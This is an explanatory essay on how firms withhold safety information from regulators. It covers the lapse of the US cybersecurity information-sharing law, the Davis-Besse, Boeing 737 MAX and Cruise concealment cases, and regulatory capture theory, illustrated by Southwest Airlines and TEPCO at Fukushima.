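The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical details of cyberattacks, such as samples of malicious code, with the government and each other. It protects those that do from lawsuits, antitrust action and public records requests. It also restricts agencies from using what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, which gives companies some protection that secrecy alone would not. Congress set the Act to expire after 10 years and did not renew it in time. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

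About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). A former Defense Department adviser had predicted that it would "almost cease to exist overnight" (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025)). Andersen's remark is more believable because he was pressing Congress to renew the law, and a sharp fall would have helped his case. He credited established relationships for the continued sharing, but worried about what would happen later.

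The only large figure for a decline is hard to trust. Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) that the volume of threat indicators passing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. He cited "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners, but did not name them or say how they had counted. He and Andersen could both be right if automated feeds shrank while people kept phoning each other, but nobody has published data that would show whether this happened.

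CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) found that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of a group that pools threat information for health organisations said companies were less willing to share with the federal government, and a software industry representative said members were involving lawyers more before sharing. Both changes would be expected if companies were again weighing the risk of lawsuits. However, this evidence consists of a few people's impressions, in an essay arguing for renewal. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group that exchanges threat data, said in October 2026 that he hadn't seen much change.

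The effect of the lapse was measurable, because the Department of Homeland Security had counted the threat indicators and defensive measures it shared with companies in earlier years. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) gives totals of 300,000 in 2017 and 12 million in 2020. No comparable official count of sharing in either direction seems to have appeared for the lapse.

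Even a good count would have been difficult to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing by itself. Companies also had reason to expect Congress to restore their protection. Senators introduced a bill during the lapse to cover it retroactively, and the February 2026 renewal did apply from the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. A company that expected this had little reason to stop sharing. The lapse is therefore good evidence against the prediction of an overnight collapse, but weak evidence about what companies would do if they thought they had lost the protection permanently.

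In late November 2026, the cyber information sharing law was due to expire again on 11 December. The House of Representatives had put a 10-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with new limits on the cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. Industry groups say another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws in response to AI-enabled attacks (Federal News Network, 2026, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*).

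## How a withheld fact becomes a wrong safety decision

The effect of lost cooperation on safety decisions is easier to trace when a firm withholds one fact that a regulator needs for one decision. When voluntary reporting lapsed in aviation and cybersecurity, nobody could say which decisions would have gone differently had it continued. Investigators and prosecutors have reconstructed three cases in which a firm withheld such a fact, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, at Boeing and at the driverless-car company Cruise.

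These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they do not show how often concealment leads to harm. Suppose concealment has caused two disasters in some industry. That is one disaster for every ten concealments if firms there hid a serious fact 20 times, but one for every 10,000 if they did it 20,000 times. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has counted the concealments that did no damage or never came to light.

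### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, was worried about cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes through which control rods enter a reactor. Cracks had already turned up at every other US plant like Davis-Besse, in Ohio, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. A cracked nozzle can leak cooling water, which contains boric acid, onto the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The inspection the NRC wanted required the reactor to be off, so its staff prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December.

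FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the plant, wanted to keep it running until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. The company told the NRC that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, as CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported. It also argued that past inspections of the lid had been good enough to show the plant was safe. Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the plant, made that argument to the NRC in autumn 2001. A jury later convicted him of concealing information and making false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008).

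The past inspections had been inadequate because boric acid had piled up on the lid and blocked the view. David Geisen, a manager, captioned photographs that supposedly showed how well the inspections had worked, but his captions left out what the Department of Justice called "mountains" of boric acid. Prosecutors won convictions against him on three of five counts.

The two men were prosecuted for what they said about inspections, not for hiding a hole that anyone had seen. They hid the fact that the company did not know the condition of its reactor lid. If the NRC had known that nobody had managed a clear look at the lid, it would have had little reason to believe that the lid was sound.

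The NRC shelved its order and let the plant run until 16 February, 47 days past the original deadline. In March, inspectors found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the six-inch-thick lid. A breach would have let cooling water escape from the reactor. Nobody was hurt, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes the damage as the most serious safety issue in US commercial nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

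The extra 47 days account for only a small part of the damage. According to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), the company had restarted the plant in May 2000 without fully identifying and stopping the leak. By the end of 2001 the reactor had been running with the leak for about 19 months, so the lid would probably have been badly corroded already even if the plant had shut down on time. The false statements mainly prolonged the danger during the weeks when the lid was weakest. An honest report in 2000 that the lid still needed cleaning and inspecting could have done much more good.

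### The inspector general's case against the NRC

The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency from inside, investigated why it had agreed to wait. In a December 2002 report, he concluded that senior safety officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown, and that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to the trade magazine ENR.

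The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), their chairman, Richard Meserve, accepted that one of the five findings was partly correct and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), the agency's defenders also argued that the staff were deciding about cracked nozzles and would have closed the plant at once if they had known about the hole.

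The purpose of the shutdown was to find out what nobody knew. The NRC also had evidence that did not depend on FirstEnergy's honesty. It knew about the cracks at similar plants, and its staff had thought the case strong enough to draft a shutdown order. The false statements gave the agency a reason to back down. If the inspector general was right about the money, the agency was also too ready to accept that reason.

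In 2005, the NRC proposed a record $5.45 million fine against FirstEnergy, with $5 million for running the Davis-Besse plant with the leak and $450,000 for other violations, including providing inaccurate information. ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator* quotes an NRC official saying that FirstEnergy had supported its request for more time with "inaccurate and incomplete information".

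The company settled the criminal case the next year for $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC (2009) reported that Siemaszko received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, and for a time could not work in the nuclear industry without his probation officer's approval.

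### The 737 MAX and the office that was not told

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in one extreme manoeuvre, a tight corkscrew turn at high speed. Passenger flights should never include such a turn, but the FAA could have refused to approve an aircraft that handled badly in it. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

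Two separate groups at the FAA evaluated the MAX. One decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in hours on a tablet, rather than "Level D", which generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. Simulator training would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines, and Boeing put the cost at $243.6 million.

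The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) gives the fullest account of what Boeing told the training group, in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true. In June 2015, Boeing staff told the group that MCAS could activate only in the extreme turn, as originally designed. Boeing later extended the system to nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but did not tell the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, partly because it still believed the original description.

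The two Boeing pilots responsible for keeping the training group informed didn't know about the change either. The chief technical pilot discovered it on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed during a simulator session. He wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. Until then, Boeing had misinformed the training group because its staff had not passed the information on to the two pilots.

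Boeing has admitted that its chief technical pilot then deliberately withheld what he had found from the FAA. When an FAA training official asked him about the simulator session, he did not mention it. A week after the session, Boeing returned the FAA's draft training report and proposed deleting MCAS from it, saying the system worked "outside normal operating envelope". The pilot repeated the request in January 2017.

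His motive is well documented. Five days before the simulator session, he had warned colleagues that telling the regulators about a possible change to another part of the flight controls would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. However, a federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, so the case for deliberate deception rests on Boeing's admission and the messages.

The FAA's training report, published in July 2017, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Neither did the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after this crash. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights.

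### What delegation left the FAA unable to see

Pilots knew so little about MCAS because Boeing concealed from the training group that the system could operate at low speeds. Boeing had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about this change, and FAA test pilots also knew by the summer of 2016, so the concealment does not explain why the agency approved the system. The problem with the approval was that few people at the agency understood what the change meant.

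Part of the reason was that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing employees, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers. The Boeing organisation it dealt with had 1,500 employees, or 60 for each FAA engineer or technical project manager in that office.

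With so few people, the FAA had to choose what to examine, and it relied on Boeing to identify the new model's significant features. Boeing did not include MCAS, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing also omitted key assumptions about how pilots would react from the safety assessment it submitted, according to the inspector general's audit (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing's briefings mentioned that MCAS could now operate at low speed but played down the importance of the change, so an FAA engineer could have heard about it and still had no reason to ask more.

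The auditors found that the delegates were not independent enough. They documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed delegates to approve something without enough time to review it. Yet Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a summary from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. That process in effect let a manufacturer decide how closely the regulator would examine its most dangerous new feature.

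The FAA still has a practical reason to delegate. The aviation blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. No realistic budget would close that gap. But to examine MCAS, the FAA needed only a few engineers and a reason to choose that system over others.

### Whether the truth would have prevented the crashes

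If the training group had known the facts in 2016, it would probably have put MCAS in its report and might have required simulator training. Pilots who knew the system existed would have had a better chance of recognising what was happening. But training would not have changed the software. The FAA's decision also bound only US airlines, and neither of the aircraft that crashed belonged to one, although Boeing left MCAS out of other airlines' manuals too.

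The second crash is even harder to blame on concealment alone. The training group learned about the wider range of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but the MAX kept flying for more than four months. FAA engineers did not begin asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS until January 2019. They concluded that Boeing's information was too unclear for an independent reviewer to understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

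Boeing was still misleading the FAA during those months. The second technical pilot told a training official that he had not known about the wider range, and he caused Boeing to give the group a misleading presentation about why MCAS was missing from the report. This may have hidden how the mistake had happened, but the FAA knew by then that its training decision rested on a false description. It did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

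Investigators disagreed about how far blame extended within Boeing. The Justice Department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff in 2020, blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, along with faulty engineering assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The prosecutors examined whether two technical pilots had defrauded one FAA office, while the committee examined the whole design and approval of the aircraft. The committee's broader explanation fits the airworthiness failures better, since the pilots had no part in them.

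### The FAA takes back a power and returns it

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, because of production defects. It left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place.

An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector checking each MAX as it left the factory would have had no reason to reject it. The FAA had taken back the power to issue these certificates, but that power had little to do with how MCAS was approved. Taking it back made more sense as a check on Boeing's factories, where serious problems later turned up.

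FAA officials tried to restore the power in August 2023. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). That month the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine against Boeing, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials. Over the next eight months the FAA found about the same production quality whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates. The FAA (2026) announced that it was returning the power to Boeing for all aircraft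 of both types from 20 July 2026.

The alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison, which the 2023 attempt had lacked. The test was imperfect because Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had a strong reason to behave well. The results also measure the quality of Boeing's production and don't show whether the company would volunteer an awkward fact about a new design.

The inspector general's office lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. One is to update the rule on certifying changes to existing aircraft models. The other is to give the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which Boeing had deceived, written procedures and formal records of what it approves.

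### The end of the criminal case

The 2021 agreement let Boeing avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families, and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The fine equaled the amount Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. The total was about ten times that saving, but Boeing faced it only because two aircraft had crashed.

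In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, after a change of president, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and the department would withdraw the charge. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

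O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Families who opposed the deal appealed, although Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families supported it. The appeals court ruled against them in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). More than seven years after the second crash, Boeing had paid heavily but had not been convicted of deceiving the FAA.

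### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car, owned by General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car dragging SF* (2024). She was seriously injured.

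For a regulator, the dragging was the most important part of the event. A human driver had caused the first collision, and a human driving the second car might also have hit her. But Cruise's software moved the car again with her underneath, and other cars in the fleet could presumably have done the same.

The next morning, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits. Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the car pulling forward and dragging the woman. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only part of the event, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise staff said they had played the whole video for officials. They admitted that they had not explained the dragging aloud, and all but one of the meetings had internet problems, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes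 on the company's investigation.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, carried out that investigation. It found that video problems had made the dragging hard or impossible for officials to see, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed it out, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures and an "us-versus-them mentality" towards officials, as IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports. They did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators in these briefings.

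Cruise was paying the firm, which gave it some reason to reach a lenient conclusion, although the report was unflattering. The video partly supports that conclusion, since staff who wanted to hide the dragging would have been unwise to play a recording of it. But they could have played it and stayed silent about the dragging, hoping nobody would notice, and the failing connection made that more likely to work. An official who cannot see the end of a video can ask to watch it again, but may not do so without knowing that the ending matters.

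Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Its written report did not mention the dragging. Employees later gave the agency video that showed it, ArcaMax reported. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission concerned the written report, so it does not contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the spoken briefings.

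The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the first meeting. The omission came after the woman's injury, but it affected how long the fleet stayed on the road while the DMV had an incomplete account of what the cars might do. The suspension suggests that a full account could have led the DMV to act sooner. But the DMV gave the failure to disclose as one of its reasons, so it may have been responding to the concealment as much as to the dragging.

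Cruise then took its cars off the road across the United States. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). The fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise settled with California's utilities commission for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the criminal fine was $500,000. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian*.

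### Deceit, confusion and unasked questions

In each case the missing fact bore directly on an expensive decision.

| Case | Decision affected | How long the regulator was misinformed | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Whether to shut the reactor by the end of 2001 | About five months | The postponed inspection |
| 737 MAX | How much training pilots needed | About two years after Boeing's pilots noticed the error | A fatal crash |
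| Cruise | Whether the cars could keep driving | Up to three weeks | Another government agency |

The durations are approximate, and at Davis-Besse the lid had been in poor condition for much longer. None of the three firms corrected the regulator before the truth came out some other way. Each error lasted until someone next got an independent look at the facts. That happened within days or weeks for a driverless car with cameras on a city street, but only after a disaster for software that did nothing noticeable on most flights.

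Davis-Besse is the clearest case of deceit, because courts convicted individuals of it. As with the falsified inspection records at Tokyo Electric Power, the regulator was relying on records of something it could not easily see for itself. At Boeing, poor communication came first, and deceit followed when correcting an honest mistake would have put the training decision at risk. Cruise may have been mostly confused in its spoken briefings, but it admitted to deceit in its written report.

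These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. From November 2016 onwards, penalties for false statements might have deterred Boeing's technical pilots. In the months before that, the pilots believed what they were telling the FAA, so penalties would have had no effect. Only better communication between Boeing's engineers and its training staff, or between the two groups at the FAA, would have helped then.

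Boeing told the government's airworthiness officials about the wider range of MCAS but hid it from its training officials. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, but its employees handed over a video that showed it. A regulator can therefore have a fact in its files and still make the wrong decision, if the people deciding have not seen it or do not realise what it means.

The regulators' own choices made each fact easier to miss. The FAA let Boeing judge which changes were significant, then asked few questions about the one Boeing had played down. The NRC did ask about the reactor lid, but accepted answers that its staff had good reason to doubt. The inspector general attributed this to concern about the company's finances, and the House committee's staff described the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing as regulatory capture. If they were right, more honesty from the firms would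 have solved only part of the problem, because officials reluctant to impose a costly decision may not act on bad news even when they get it.

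## Regulatory capture: cooperation without scrutiny

A regulator can get everything it asks for from a firm and still fail the public if its officials have come to put the industry's interests first. Such capture is hard to recognise from outside because a captured regulator, like one that has earned a firm's trust, meets the firm often and rarely fines it.

### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term "capture" for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused much of that shift.

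Many accusations of capture fail on the last point. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined to take the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it is evidence only of what Olney expected.

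In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. He encouraged a similar shortcut, telling researchers to infer a policy's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard for proving capture will miss some real cases, because an industry that wins officials over through informal contact leaves few documents. The standard is sensible for a historian, but a legislature deciding whether to audit a safety agency can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

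Stigler was mainly worried about rules that protect established firms from new competitors. Safety regulators more often face what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or poorly enforced. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulator or a new one. They think weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. Scrapping the rules is a poor remedy for corrosive capture because it gives the industry more of what it wants.

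### How officials come to side with an industry

The most obvious route is material reward, such as donations to the politicians who control an agency's budget or later jobs for its officials. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella added threats to this account, because an official who wants to serve the public may still give way to a firm that can sue the agency or campaign against it politically. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a future job can work better than a bribe. Someone has to propose a bribe, and a colleague may report it, whereas officials who notice that lenient colleagues get good jobs have a reason to be lenient without anyone proposing it.

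Officials may also side with a firm because they depend on it for information. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator that politicians ask to report on a firm whose condition only the firm knows. The regulator can gather some information itself, but doing so takes resources, so it has a reason to rely on whatever the firm supplies. The FAA relied on Boeing in a similar way when it let the company identify the significant features of the 737 MAX.

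Too much information can have a similar effect. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in 2010 that US administrative law does nothing to limit how much material companies can send an agency, and gives them reasons to send more. Other groups then drop out because they cannot afford to keep up. Industry usually files the largest share of comments on a proposed rule, and Coglianese and colleagues note that a single comment can run to hundreds of pages. Suppose the file on a rule reaches 10,000 pages and the public has 60 days to respond. Although the whole file is public, a charity with one analyst who reads 50 pages each working day will get through about a fifth of it, so only the industry and the agency will know everything it says.

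Regulatory capture is hardest to detect when it works through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who spend years among an industry's engineers may adopt their assumptions without noticing. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) makes the related point that policymakers from the same class background as business leaders tend to judge economic conditions as they do. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that firms set out to create the shared outlook. By that standard, an outlook that officials and firms share only because they attended the same engineering schools is not capture, though it may serve the public badly.

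### What the revolving door does

Critics often blame regulatory capture on officials who move between an agency and the industry it oversees. According to an article from the Chicago Booth business school, critics of this "revolving door" have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to collect data.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Braithwaite and Makkai's study of Australian nursing home inspectors, separates three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems firms face in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Hoping for a future industry job predicted identification and sympathy, but having held one in the past did not.

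Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how toughly they enforced the rules. An inspector could sympathise with a struggling home and still cite it for violations. The researchers also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, which could make it more lenient over time even if no inspector's attitudes changed.

Studies of other agencies have found both leniency and tougher enforcement among officials who later took private-sector jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that, overall, lawyers who left the US securities regulator for private law firms had enforced more aggressively. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning hard cases, whereas an examiner may have more to gain by being agreeable. Safety inspectors could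 face either incentive, depending on whether firms want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly or people who have been lenient with them.

A ban on such moves would therefore remove a temptation for some officials and a reason to work hard for others, and would make it more difficult to recruit people who understand the technology. The nursing home researchers concluded that restricting the revolving door was a flawed policy, because capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on fixed traits formed by past jobs.

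### Why friendly contact helps and harms

Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite surveyed 96 Australian regulators in the 1980s to learn which cooperated with firms instead of prosecuting them. Cooperation was more common where an agency oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and where many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that capture and corruption also grow under these conditions. People who expect to keep meeting for years can build the trust that both candour and bribery require.

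The standard precautions against capture also reduce cooperation. Rotating inspectors, for example, makes it harder for a firm to win them over, but it also makes them less likely to know a plant well enough for workers to tell them about a pump that worries them.

*Tripartism* (1991), an article by Ayres and Braithwaite, models how an agency's sympathy for a firm affects enforcement. Suppose the agency gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. In Scholz's game between a firm and an agency, punishing a firm that evades the rules raises the agency's payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the firm's from 5 to 1. The agency's gain from punishing is then (1 − *a*) − 4*a*, or 1 − 5*a*, so it stops punishing once *a* exceeds one fifth.

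Sympathy also makes the agency less likely to betray a firm that complies. Turning strict on such a firm raises the agency's own payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts the firm's from 3 to 0. Once sympathy is counted, the agency's gain is 2(1 − *a*) − 3*a*, or 2 − 5*a*, which disappears only when *a* reaches two fifths. With these numbers, the agency becomes lenient with cheating firms at a much lower value of *a* than it takes to make it a reliable partner for honest ones.

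The result changes if the agency has more to lose from evasion. Suppose that leaving evasion unpunished gives the agency −7 instead of 0, because the plant might explode. Punishing then improves the agency's payoff by 8, and it keeps punishing until *a* reaches two thirds. If *a* is between two fifths and two thirds, the agency keeps its word to firms that comply and still punishes those that don't. Ayres and Braithwaite reach their surprising conclusion that some capture is desirable by this reasoning. The numbers are illustrative, but the example suggests that officials can sympathize somewhat with firms and still punish evasion if they fear accidents enough.

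Coglianese and colleagues defend limited favours to firms because a regulator that grants none may get no information from them. They want agencies to weigh the risk of bias against the risk of ignorance. For example, when neighbours of large US livestock farms complained about the air, the Environmental Protection Agency reportedly offered the farms an amnesty for any clean-air violations it found if they would install monitors. An environmental group could fairly call that a gift to polluters, but it was also a way to get measurements the agency did not have.

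The favour serves the public only if the information benefits the public more than the favour harms it, and an official who likes the firm is badly placed to judge that. Coglianese and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some conversations secret for three to five years before publishing the records, with auditors looking for abuses in the meantime. They also point out that an agency has to justify a new rule with evidence on the public record, so it must eventually confirm what it heard in private.

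Choosing regulators carefully may also help. The model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) suggests that politicians can do better with a regulator who starts out more hostile to the industry than they are but can be won over, because the industry then has to improve its proposals to change the regulator's mind.

### Southwest Airlines keeps flying

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. It told the FAA through a programme that lets airlines avoid fines by reporting their own violations, provided they stop them at once. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the disclosure. But the aircraft, six of which turned out to have cracks, carried passengers for another nine days and 1,451 flights without the inspections.

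These were early fatigue cracks, which are not immediately dangerous but can eventually cause catastrophic failure. According to Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, the inspector was close to Southwest's senior managers, and FAA staff warned the airline about upcoming inspections. Two other FAA inspectors objected, and when their superiors did not act, they went to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

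Unlike Boeing, Southwest told its regulator the crucial fact, but the inspector did not act on it. The disclosure protected the airline from a penalty while the violation continued, so passengers lost the programme's main benefit.

The evidence for capture is fairly good by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the law defined what safety required and the inspector plainly departed from it in the airline's favour. The evidence that Southwest had cultivated him for that purpose is weaker, and the case concerns one FAA office. Reiss warns against condemning the whole system of voluntary reporting because of this case. She cites an estimate that the FAA's voluntary programmes had produced about 900,000 reports, and notes that fatal airline accidents had become extremely rare, though she does not claim that the reports caused this.

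Reiss also gives an example of how easily suspicion of capture can mislead. In April 2011 part of the fuselage skin tore open on another Southwest 737 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Early findings by accident investigators indicated that Southwest had done the required inspections, even though its history made capture an obvious explanation. They also indicated that neither the airline, Boeing nor the FAA had expected that part of the aircraft to crack at that age. The FAA quickly ordered new inspections.

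### Tokyo Electric Power and Fukushima

The Japanese case did far more damage. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had concealed cracks in equipment at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Officials gave the company his name. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not tell the public until August 2002 that it suspected TEPCO of falsifying inspection and repair records in 29 cases, some dating from the 1980s. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

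TEPCO had a reason to hide cracks that was unrelated to friendly officials. Japanese rules then had no proper standard for deciding when a worn part was still safe, so reporting even a harmless crack could lead to a long and expensive shutdown. The government later introduced such a standard. But officials also revealed an informant's identity to TEPCO, the company he had accused, which is hard to explain unless they valued their relationship with TEPCO more than the information he could give them. The disclosure also gave other engineers a reason to keep quiet.

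After the scandal, NISA remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

The commission concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. It said their roles had reversed, with the companies using their greater knowledge to delay or soften new safety rules. For example, officials had told the companies they need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission also documented lobbying by the industry's federation. Its finding meets Carpenter and Moss's standard better than most accusations of capture do, because it includes evidence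 of what the industry did, not just of who benefited.

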